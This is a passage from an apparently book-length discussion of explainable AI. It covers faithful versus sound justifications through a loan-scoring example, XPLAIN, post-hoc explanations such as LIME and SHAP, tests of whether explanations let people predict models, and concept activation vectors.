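| You missed three car-loan payments this year | No | Yes | The bank has grounds to refuse her, but she has learned nothing about her score |
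| You applied in the last week of the month | No | No | Nothing about the formula or the merits of the refusal |

The second letter gives her a valid complaint but does not entitle her to a loan, because the address did not decide her case. The neighbour has a much stronger complaint, because the bank refused him over his short stay at his address, which predicts nothing.

The third letter is the most likely to mislead her. It gives a decent argument for refusing her, since she did miss the payments and a sensible lender would worry about them. But the formula has no term for payment history, so the letter gives her no way to predict what the bank will do next. If she catches up on the car loan and nothing else changes, her score will still be −2.5. Someone else who missed three payments but has an income of 1, an average debt and an average time at their address will score 2 and get the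 loan.

The fourth letter is worthless, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. Her debt is as high as it was before the letter, and a bad argument for a decision doesn't weaken any good arguments for it.

A loan applicant can't tell from the letter alone whether the reason it gives is faithful or sound. Someone has to change the inputs and see what happens to the score to check that the reason is faithful, and look at who repaid to check that it is sound. A bank that has done only one of these checks has no evidence about the other question.

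### Building the reasons in

William Swartout, then at MIT, thought almost any expert system would lack the reasons behind its rules, as MYCIN did. A programmer needs the reasons to write the program, but the program runs well without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) defines a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its domain. Swartout's domain was digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. The toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one. An MIT program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, recommended doses and lowered them for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive.

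In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask him questions aloud. One of them asked why the program was temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not have given that answer because it could only translate its own code into English. For a patient with a thyroid condition, for example, it reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, among several steps that only kept its records in order.

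*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* rejects the simple solution of storing a written reason next to each rule, partly because a programmer can change the rule and forget to change the text. The program would then give a reason for something it no longer does. Programmers would also have to foresee every question a user might ask.

Swartout instead built an automatic programmer that rewrote most of the Digitalis Advisor and recorded why it wrote each part. It used a *domain model*, which held facts about causes, and *domain principles*, which held methods for using such facts. For example, low potassium and too much digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. One common-sense principle was to reduce the dose if a patient has something that worsens a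 harmful effect of the drug.

Each principle had a goal, a rationale and a method. The automatic programmer began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. The rationale in the principle for that goal was a pattern to look for in the domain model, a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as extra digitalis. Low potassium and high calcium both fitted the pattern. For each match, the programmer filled in the method and wrote code to check the level and reduce the dose if necessary. It also had to handle patients with both problems, for whom the finished program makes both reductions.

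When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why?". XPLAIN looks up the part of the record that led to this question. It states the goal (anticipating toxicity), puts the matching facts into sentences (low potassium and extra digitalis can both cause the same dangerous heart rhythm), and ends with the method (lowering the dose if potassium is low). If the doctor then asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity.

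Unlike the bank's third letter, these justifications are also faithful, because the principle about harmful effects is the actual reason the program contains a potassium check. XPLAIN achieves both goals because its designer made it derive its rules from the reasons that justify them. This doesn't guarantee that the reasons are true. If someone had entered a false causal link into the domain model, the system would have written code based on it and justified that code in the same way.

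Machine learning removes the step that XPLAIN recorded, because nobody chooses a neural network's weights by applying a principle. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders and insects from pictures. A user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. This reply explains where the rule came from, but it justifies the rule only if the labels were right, which the user has to check elsewhere.

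### Explaining from a separate line of reasoning

While Swartout tied the explanation to the way the program was built, Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, deliberately loosened the tie between an explanation and the system's own reasoning. They complained that most explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than its users. They argued that a useful explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They therefore treated explanation as a hard problem in its own right and gave it to a separate problem-solving process.

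In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk applied the idea to plans for machining parts on a lathe. When a user questions some aspect of a plan, their tool uses a formal and an informal knowledge base to look for lines of reasoning that could justify it. The tool doesn't consult the record of how the planning system reached the plan.

People do something similar when they teach. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) gives the example of centrifugal force, which adults use to explain everyday observations to children although physicists don't regard it as a true force. Southwick thought an explanation could be useful without being completely true if it fitted the listener's picture of the subject. He also described BLAH, an early system that reasoned from one set of information and could draw its explanations from another.

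The drawback is that a reconstructed explanation can be just like the bank's third letter. If the planning system reached a good plan through faulty reasoning, an engineer who reads only the reconstruction won't find out, and the same reasoning may produce a worse plan next time. This may not matter to someone who only has to decide whether to use today's plan.

### Reasons that persuade and reasons that inform

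*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested whether people respond to justifications by comparing them with two other types of explanation. Southwick illustrates the three types with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter in a stalled car. A *trace* gives the step the program took from the user's report of a spluttering engine to a possible filter fault. A *strategy* explanation gives the program's plan, which was to check the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A *justification* gives the underlying reason: a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor.

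Ye and Johnson had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, with all three types of explanation available. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

Twenty people is a small sample, but the larger problem is that the experiment measured auditors' willingness to accept advice, which helps them only if the advice is right. Ye and Johnson expected their results to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, matter a great deal and can't easily be checked. Those are also the fields where a convincing bad reason would do the most damage, because nobody would find the mistake quickly.

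Justifications can improve people's opinion of aspects of a system that the justifications don't change. In a dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, people who received justifications also rated the system better on other measures, including ease of use, which the justifications had not changed. *What Did I Say Again* (Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier, 2024) describes a similar result for PhoneBot, a shopping assistant that justified each suggested phone by how well it ranked in the shop's catalogue on the features the customer wanted. Customers found the assistant more transparent when it gave these justifications. People in a study who call a system transparent may mean only that it gave them a reason.

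Recommender systems suggest films, books or products. Researchers who work on them have a practical motive for separating good reasons from persuasive ones, since a shop may want to sell a book that the customer won't enjoy. Schott and colleagues cite Nava Tintarev's list of aims, which separates effectiveness (helping users make decisions) from persuasiveness (convincing them to try or buy). In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) found a simple way to tell whether an explanation is effective or persuasive.

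In one study, 34 people saw explanations for book recommendations with the title and author hidden. Each person rated the book from the explanation alone, then read about the book and rated it again. If an explanation helps people judge the book, the two ratings should be about the same. If it merely promotes the book, the first rating will be higher.

One explanation, a chart of how readers with similar tastes had rated the book, led people to give books higher ratings at first than they did after reading about them. The two ratings were much closer when the explanation listed matching keywords from the book or showed which of the person's own past ratings had led to the recommendation. The second rating is only a stand-in for one made after reading the book, but comparing the two helps measure how well an explanation lets people judge whether they will like it. Questions about trust or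 satisfaction don't measure this, and the chart could easily have scored highest on them.

An explanation may not need to contain a reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the favour was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. It worked no better than giving no reason when the favour was large.

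*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) describes an experiment with a prototype app that recommended meals. Thirty people, in three groups, received either no explanation, a real explanation or a "placebic" one that had the form of an explanation but conveyed no information. People reported similar levels of trust with the placebic and real explanations. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and people may respond differently when the decision matters more than choosing a meal. Still, the result shows why a designer can't conclude from a rise in trust that users have received a good reason.

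### The argument from medicine

Some philosophers think that most users need justification more than transparency. The best-known version of the argument is in Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019).

1. Doctors act properly when they prescribe a treatment that has been shown to work, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. What makes this proper is the evidence of results, since theories about how treatments work are often incomplete or wrong.
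3. Researchers can collect the same kind of evidence about an AI system by comparing its answers with what happens to patients.
4. So doctors can properly rely on a well-tested system that nobody can explain, and evidence that its answers are good matters more than an account of how it reaches them.

The first premise is hard to deny. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors were using digitalis itself in the eighteenth century, long before anyone could have written a domain model for it.

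The second premise also has good support. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The reasoning seemed excellent, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. A program like XPLAIN, given what cardiologists believed at the time, would have readily justified those prescriptions. Evidence about results therefore counts against some justifications as well as against the demand for transparency.

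A doctor might want to justify either her reliance on a system or a particular answer it gives, and the two should be kept separate. London's evidence that the system is usually right supports relying on it. The "justifiability" that Muralidharan and Savulescu want concerns the particular answer, and a validation study can support reliance on a system without justifying any one of its answers.

The third premise seems the weakest. A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model may depend on something local, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. It can then do well in a study there and badly elsewhere. Some systems also keep learning after doctors start using them. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a thesis on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, includes an article written with Robert Sparrow on how the performance of such systems can vary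 over time and from place to place. Last year's trial is weaker evidence about a system that has changed since. London could accept that these problems require more testing, but some knowledge of how the system works would help researchers decide what to test.

Zerilli takes a middle position in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He argues that we can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from the kind of explanation we give for each other's actions, in terms of something like beliefs and aims. The bank might say that the system treats heavy debt as a sign of trouble and aims to avoid defaults, which doesn't require citing the model's weights. But Zerilli requires the explanation to track the system's behaviour, so the letter about missed car payments would fail. He also allows that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

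### From the average to the single case

Evidence about the average patient may not apply to the one a doctor is treating. For example, a diagnostic system might be right about 950 of 1,000 patients. Of these 1,000, 900 are ordinary cases, and the system is right about 882 of them, or 98%. The other 100 have had an operation that changes how their scans look, and the system is right about only 68 of them. The overall accuracy of 95% is correct, but it would badly mislead a doctor whose patient has had the operation.

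A defender of London's argument can reply that the doctor should use the 68%, which is still evidence of results and can be measured without knowing how the system works. The reply works when someone has thought to count those patients separately and there are enough of them. But every patient belongs to many groups at once, and the group of people who resemble this one in every way that matters may contain three people or none. The doctor still has to decide whether the usual figures apply, and a reason specific to the case can help. If she learns that the diagnosis rests on a shadow near the site of the operation, she knows to check that shadow.

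The loan example also shows that a decision can be well justified and still be wrong about the person it concerns. Suppose that 30 of every 100 borrowers with the applicant's figures default, and that the bank makes $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. Lending to all 100 would earn $70,000 and lose $180,000. The bank has good reason to refuse them all, yet 70 of them would have repaid, and the applicant is probably one of those. The bank can justify the refusal by its losses over many loans, but those losses don't show that she is a bad borrower, and a letter implying that she is would be unsound.

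The other main objection is that people and programs can find persuasive reasons for wrong answers. Users want to understand a system's decision, but Miller writes that designers who mainly want users to trust the system may in some cases care more about persuading them that the decision is correct than about conveying its true cause.

The easier it would have been to find a convincing reason for the opposite answer, the less a reason should reassure us. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a separate explainer, of the kind Wick and Thompson proposed, looks for a convincing reason for each answer. If it finds one for 72 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, then 72 of the 90 answers with convincing reasons are right. That is still 80%, so a convincing reason gives the user no evidence that an answer is right. If it still finds reasons for 72 right answers but for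 only 6 wrong ones, then 72 of 78 are right, or 92%, and a convincing reason is evidence that the answer is right.

The explainer is therefore useful only if it sometimes fails to justify an answer, and fails more often when the answer is wrong. Few evaluations of explanations report these failure rates, although they would be easy to measure. The rates matter more now that language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer.

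Southwick warned in 1991 that some explanations make a user happy with a conclusion without giving her the information she would need to refute it. He proposed judging explanations by whether users can act on a conclusion or refute it. By that standard, "our system is 95% accurate" is a poor explanation because a patient can't argue with it. Another doctor can look at the scan and disagree with "The scan shows a shadow here", so that explanation is better.

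Patients also have a stake in this. Hatherley adopts a definition of the doctor's role that includes explaining treatment options and obtaining informed consent, and a doctor who knows only a system's success rate can explain little to the patient. In another article in the thesis, Hatherley, Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that the benefits of an accurate system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. Clinicians may therefore be right to prefer a somewhat less accurate system that they can interpret.

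## Do explanations give understanding, or only a reason to accept the output?

A system's past results can give a doctor excellent grounds for accepting its diagnosis, even if she has no idea what would change that diagnosis. To understand the system, she needs to grasp it well enough to predict, question or correct its behaviour with new patients.

Papers on explainable AI often promise understanding without saying how to tell whether a person has it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing understanding by what people can do, and sorts the relevant abilities into six groups. The loan decision can illustrate them.

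| Ability | Example from the loan decision |
|---|---|
| Recognising what an output refers to | Knowing that −2.5 is a score and means a refusal |
| Assessing whether something about the system is inadequate | Noticing that a recent move should not cost half a point |
| Predicting what the system will output | Working out that the neighbour will get a refusal too |
| Intervening to get a different result | Finding that a debt of one sixth would bring approval |
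| Explaining how the result came about | Setting out how the three terms add up to −2.5 |
| Designing a system that meets given requirements | Writing a new formula that predicts default without using the address |

The abilities lower in the table tend to demand more, but a person can have one without those above it. Someone who can explain every step of the formula may know too little about lending to assess it. Similarly, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who could see the weights did worse at catching a serious mistake.

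Not everyone needs the most demanding ability, either. Speith and colleagues imagine a system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant needs to assess whether a protected trait influenced her ranking. An auditor also needs to predict whether the system will keep treating groups fairly, and a developer needs to be able to change it if it doesn't. An explanation that is enough for the applicant could be useless to the developer.

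The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that such abilities result from interpretability rather than constitute it. A person might understand a system well but be unable to put that understanding into words. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but someone who oversees a system has to be able to act on what she understands. People can also seem to have an ability they lack, since anyone can repeat an explanation they have just read, and a guess will often be right if a system has only two outputs. Speith and colleagues answer that, in a careful test, people have to reformulate the explanation or predict the system's outputs in a range of new cases.

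Krishnan also doubts that the concept is worth defining, because society wants fair and safe systems and we can aim for those directly. But a fair system may give a rejected applicant no way to know that it is fair. Krishnan's point is stronger for a patient who only wants the right treatment, where it is close to London's argument about well-tested systems.

### The feeling of having understood

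Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people systematically overrate how well they understand everyday objects, and that the gap becomes clear when they have to explain how the objects work. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who were reading AI explanations. Forty people in a moderated study and 107 in an online one used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values to try to work out from single cases how the model behaved in general. They rated their understanding lower after being tested on it than they had before.

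Such a display could mislead because it looks the same for different kinds of model. In the bank's linear formula, the applicant can infer from a share of −3 for a debt of 1 that any other unit of debt will also count for −3. In a model with curves and interactions, the same −3 may hold only for her case.

The lower ratings don't prove that the earlier ones were wrong, since a hard test can make people underrate their understanding. But they suggest that a designer who asks users whether they understand may get a different answer after the users have had to apply what they learned. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) likewise hold in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that finding an explanation clear is not enough to demonstrate understanding.

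### The charge of "ersatz understanding"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post-hoc explanations encourage this false confidence. They make no such complaint about models simple enough for a person to read. For a doctor who uses a black box, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The explanation comes from a second, simpler model, which engineers fit to the black box's outputs and not to the original patient data.
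2. This second model did not produce the diagnosis, and it can't match the black box everywhere, or nobody would need the black box.
3. So the reasons it supplies need not be the actual reasons for the diagnosis, or have any causal connection with it.
4. Such reasons are unlikely to help anyone understand how the black box works, but they leave people with the impression that they understand it better.
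5. Post-hoc explanations therefore give only "ersatz understanding".

The description of a second model closely fits a method called LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. But some post-hoc explanations don't need a second model. A program can find a counterfactual explanation by running the black box itself on altered inputs. If it reports that a smaller debt would have led to approval, that is true of the black box. Babic and colleagues include counterfactuals among the explanations they criticise, so their conclusion covers explanations that their opening premise does not.

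When an explanation comes from a second model, that model does sometimes disagree with the black box. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. A user therefore needs to know how often the two models disagree, and on which cases.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that anyone can establish this, arguing that the explaining tool needs explanation as much as the black box does, which leads to an endless regress. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people generally know how such tools work. They may not know whether the tool describes the black box correctly, but for some kinds of explanation there is no serious doubt. For example, running the model once more can confirm a counterfactual. Buijsman is less convincing about heatmaps, which he also takes to be correct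 about part of a model's behaviour. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, some heatmaps barely depended on the model.

Whether an explanation based on a different model can give the actual reasons for an output depends on what counts as a reason. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations don't replicate the black box's process. It argues that they can still give doctors a *functional* understanding, which is knowledge of how a change in the input would change the output. It cites an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved people's ability to predict such changes. A doctor who knows that the diagnosis would be different without a certain shadow on the scan has some causal knowledge of the system, even if she knows nothing about its layers and weights.

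This seems right, and it means that the charge of ersatz understanding applies only to understanding of the system's inner workings. A doctor is mistaken if she believes that the network calculates using LIME's linear model. But if she believes only that removing the shadow would change the diagnosis, and it would, then her understanding is genuine.

Another argument in the defence is weaker. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts also explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and we rely on those experts anyway. That may show that critics apply a double standard, but we could equally remove it by trusting experts' explanations less. A patient can also ask her doctor what the advice would be if the scan were different, but she can't get answers to further questions from a fixed heatmap.

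They also argue that doctors can justify their decisions better by combining post-hoc explanations with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and what data it learned from. This gives a doctor more reason to accept an output, but she could have all of this information and still be unable to predict any of the system's diagnoses.

Like London, Babic and colleagues think a reason to accept the output is enough in most of medicine, and they want regulators to ask for more clinical trials and insist less on explanations. They make an exception for decisions about who gets scarce treatment, such as dialysis, where fairness may require a model that people can understand.

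They also suggest letting users ask for the system's output on altered inputs, mainly to make them more willing to accept its predictions. This would also let users practise predicting the system's output, one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues count as understanding. They also accept that researchers may learn from approximations of a black box by using many of them to generate hypotheses. These researchers use the same kind of simplified model as the doctor, but they know it is a simplification and test the hypotheses they draw from it.

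### When a false model helps

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the argument of Babic and colleagues in a weaker form that is harder to refute. On this version, an explaining model computes something different from the black box and matches it imperfectly, so it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists work with simplified models all the time.

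His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but a student who learns the law gains some real understanding of why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*.

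Fleisher thinks LIME's linear models can help in similar ways. They are simple enough to follow, and they show which features make no important difference, for instance by greying out parts of a picture. They also focus on the small changes that an applicant could realistically make. In one case, LIME revealed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's model didn't calculate the way the classifier did, but a developer who learned about the snow could predict that the classifier would misidentify a wolf photographed on grass.

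The loan example shows what such a model can and can't provide. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a network that, for debts above the average, behaves like this:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt²

The refused applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 1, so she scores −2. The straight line 4 − 6 × debt touches this curve at her debt. The table compares the line with the curve as her debt falls.

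| Debt | Network's score | Line's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −1.43 | −1.4 |
| 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.1 |

If the bank tells her that the line is an approximation for debts between 0.9 and 1.1, she can use it to predict her score to within 0.03. If the bank presents the line as its actual scoring method, she may pay her debt down to 0.65, expect a loan and be refused again.

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but asks whether current methods meet the standards that make idealisation work in science. Her example of a failed idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

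Sullivan proposes testing an explanation by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model's decision stays the same. Suppose the bank, still using its original formula, explains each refusal by naming the two inputs with the largest terms. For both the refused applicant and her neighbour, these are income and debt. Without the address term, she scores −2 and is still refused, so her explanation passes. Her neighbour would score 0.25 and get the loan, so his explanation fails because it leaves out the deciding factor.

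Physicists can work out where the ideal gas law is accurate without testing it case by case. They can calculate the effect of the forces between molecules and show that it is tiny at low pressure and high temperature, and they know to use a different equation at high pressure. People usually can't derive in the same way where a linear approximation to a neural network will become inaccurate.

Fleisher replies that scientists are in much the same position with many models of complex things, such as the evolution of food-sharing among vampire bats, and judge those models by the accuracy of their predictions. He admits that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare at present. His argument therefore refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations can't give understanding in principle, but doesn't show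 how often they do.

The comparison with science holds when users know that an explanation is a simplification, know which cases it covers, and have evidence that it works for them. According to Zhu and colleagues, a simplification must also preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. The comparison fails when people mistake the simplified model for the real one or apply it outside its range. Sullivan notes that the gas law succeeds largely because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Most patients and loan applicants don't know enough about machine learning to do the same, so someone has to tell them where an explanation is inaccurate.

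An explanation can also be true but give little understanding. If the refused applicant hears only that a debt of one sixth would have brought approval, she doesn't know what a debt of one half would do, or whether a higher income would help. Buijsman draws on the philosopher James Woodward's view that explanations show how an outcome depends on its causes, so a good one answers many questions about what would happen if things were different. Researchers can test understanding by asking people such questions and counting the right answers.

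### Asking people to predict the model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two tests to measure how much explanations improve people's ability to predict a model's output. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

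Earlier experiments often made it too easy to predict a model's output. Some showed people explanations for the same cases they had to predict, even though a LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output. If a model is usually right, people can also predict its output well by giving the correct answer, without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal gave no explanations for the cases people had to predict, and balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them.

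The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted whether a film review was positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations or from studying the examples twice.

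Of the five types of explanation, two clearly helped in some settings. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that showed a similar example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. No method clearly improved forward simulation across the two kinds of data, and a combination of four methods didn't clearly help in any setting.

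Even the two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report twenty overlapping comparisons, and at the usual threshold chance alone would produce about one positive result. The margins of error were mostly nine or ten points either way, so the study could also have missed moderate benefits. The study is weak evidence that any particular method fails, but it is a good reason not to assume that an explanation gives people understanding just because it describes the model.

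An explanation of one output may not help people predict another, as one film review shows. The network classed a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for conditions that make the same output very likely, explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced that word and a few other words had changed. The explanation didn't help them, because it covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet".

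The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings, although they hadn't clearly improved predictions. In general, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with anything from 3 percentage points fewer correct predictions to 5 more. This is stronger evidence against relying on the feeling of understanding than Chromik and colleagues' result, because Hase and Bansal compared people's ratings with how well they predicted.

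### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Researchers have applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write about themselves. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer outputs. The explanations helped predict how a model would summarise news, but left much more room for improvement for medical suggestions.

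*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for three small open models. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, replaced the human predictor. It saw a passage, a question and a small model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The table gives the increase in predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer, as a range across the three models.

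| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text that another language model had reworded | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence did far better than a smoothly reworded explanation, so fluency wasn't what helped. The explanations that models wrote after answering, the kind a user gets by asking a chatbot why it gave an answer, helped only a little.

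Most of the large gain from chains of thought did not depend on which model wrote them, so it is weak evidence that they reveal how a particular model works. Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a *different* model. Chains from Llama, one of the three models, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the other two by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own chains.

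One of their examples suggests why. GPT-5-mini learned from a model's chain of thought that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped it predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but any careful model would decline. Learning this fact about the passage is closer to gaining knowledge of the domain than to understanding a particular system. The main comparison also involved no people, so it doesn't measure how much a human reader would gain.

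### Predicting the AI and deciding well

Prediction tests are useful only if they measure an ability that people need. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such a test with a real decision. The study used a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from pictures and explained its answers with either examples or general rules. In one online experiment, people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. In another, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help.

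Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the decision task. Neither did the trust and preferences people reported, even when they reported them during the decision task itself. A designer choosing between the two kinds of explanation based on which made the AI easier to predict, or which people liked more, could have chosen the wrong one.

Part of the mismatch may come from the test, because people who predict an AI's decision while looking at its explanation may only have to read off the answer. Hase and Bansal took care to prevent this. But even a stricter test wouldn't measure whether people can assess the AI's decision, which for meals takes some knowledge of food.

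## Conceptualisation: what the system's terms mean

Someone who knows a lot about food can still misjudge an AI's verdict that a meal is "high in fat". She may be thinking of grams per portion, while the people who labelled the training data went by the share of calories from fat. Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt had this kind of problem in mind in 2005 when they listed conceptualisation as a goal of explanation, to help users who don't know what a term in the answer means.

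The problem is harder with neural networks because they form their own internal categories during training, and people may have no words for these categories.

### A true reason, misunderstood

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that her debt cost her 3 points, and that 30 of every 100 borrowers with her figures default. The explanation of her score is faithful, and the default rate is sound. But she takes "default" to mean never paying the money back. She has always paid her debts in the end, so she concludes that the bank has confused her with less honest people.

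The bank counts a loan as a default if any payment is 90 days late within the first two years. Suppose that 12 of the 30 defaulters eventually pay in full, after the bank has sold their loans to a debt collector at a loss. Then only 18 of every 100 borrowers never repay. The applicant has misread the figure, and she should worry instead about falling three months behind, say because her work is seasonal. By the bank's definition, a borrower who makes every payment 80 days late never defaults, and neither does one who stops paying in the third year.

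A sentence in the letter would fix this. For systems with hundreds of connected terms, some researchers write the definitions as an *ontology*, a formal list of the things in a domain and how they relate. Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe an ontology's statements as ruling out unintended readings. In their example of a university, one statement requires every researcher to have a PhD. This would correct a visitor who thinks of doctoral students as researchers and so misunderstands the university's count of researchers. But it doesn't show whether the staff who enter the data follow the definition.

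### Finding a direction for a concept

Definitions like these exist because somebody chose the terms, which isn't true of the categories inside an image classifier. Each layer of the network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A zoologist may want to know whether stripes matter when the network labels a picture "zebra", but none of the numbers is labelled "stripes".

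Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to ask. The user defines a concept by giving examples of it, and the method works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
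3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*, v.
4. For each zebra picture x, calculate whether a small step along v would raise the network's zebra score.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

If f(x) stands for the picture's activations and h for the zebra score as a function of them, step 4 calculates

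S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The final result is

concept score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

For a small example, take a layer with only two activations and let v = (0.8, 0.6).

| Zebra picture | ∇h | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 |
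| D | (0.5, 2) | 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 |
| E | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the concept score is 0.8. The method uses only the sign of each value, so picture E counts as much as picture D even though its zebra score responds far less.

Even a random set of pictures will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, the method linked stripes to zebras, red to fire engines and Siberian huskies to dogsleds.

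The word "stripes" still comes from the user, and the direction captures whatever sets her examples apart from the random pictures. If all her striped things were animals on grass, the direction may partly mean "outdoors". When Kim and colleagues made a direction from pictures of models who were women and used it to sort pictures of neckties, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions. Someone who reads that "stripes" matter for zebras therefore needs to see the example pictures, because they define the term.

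### Building the concepts in

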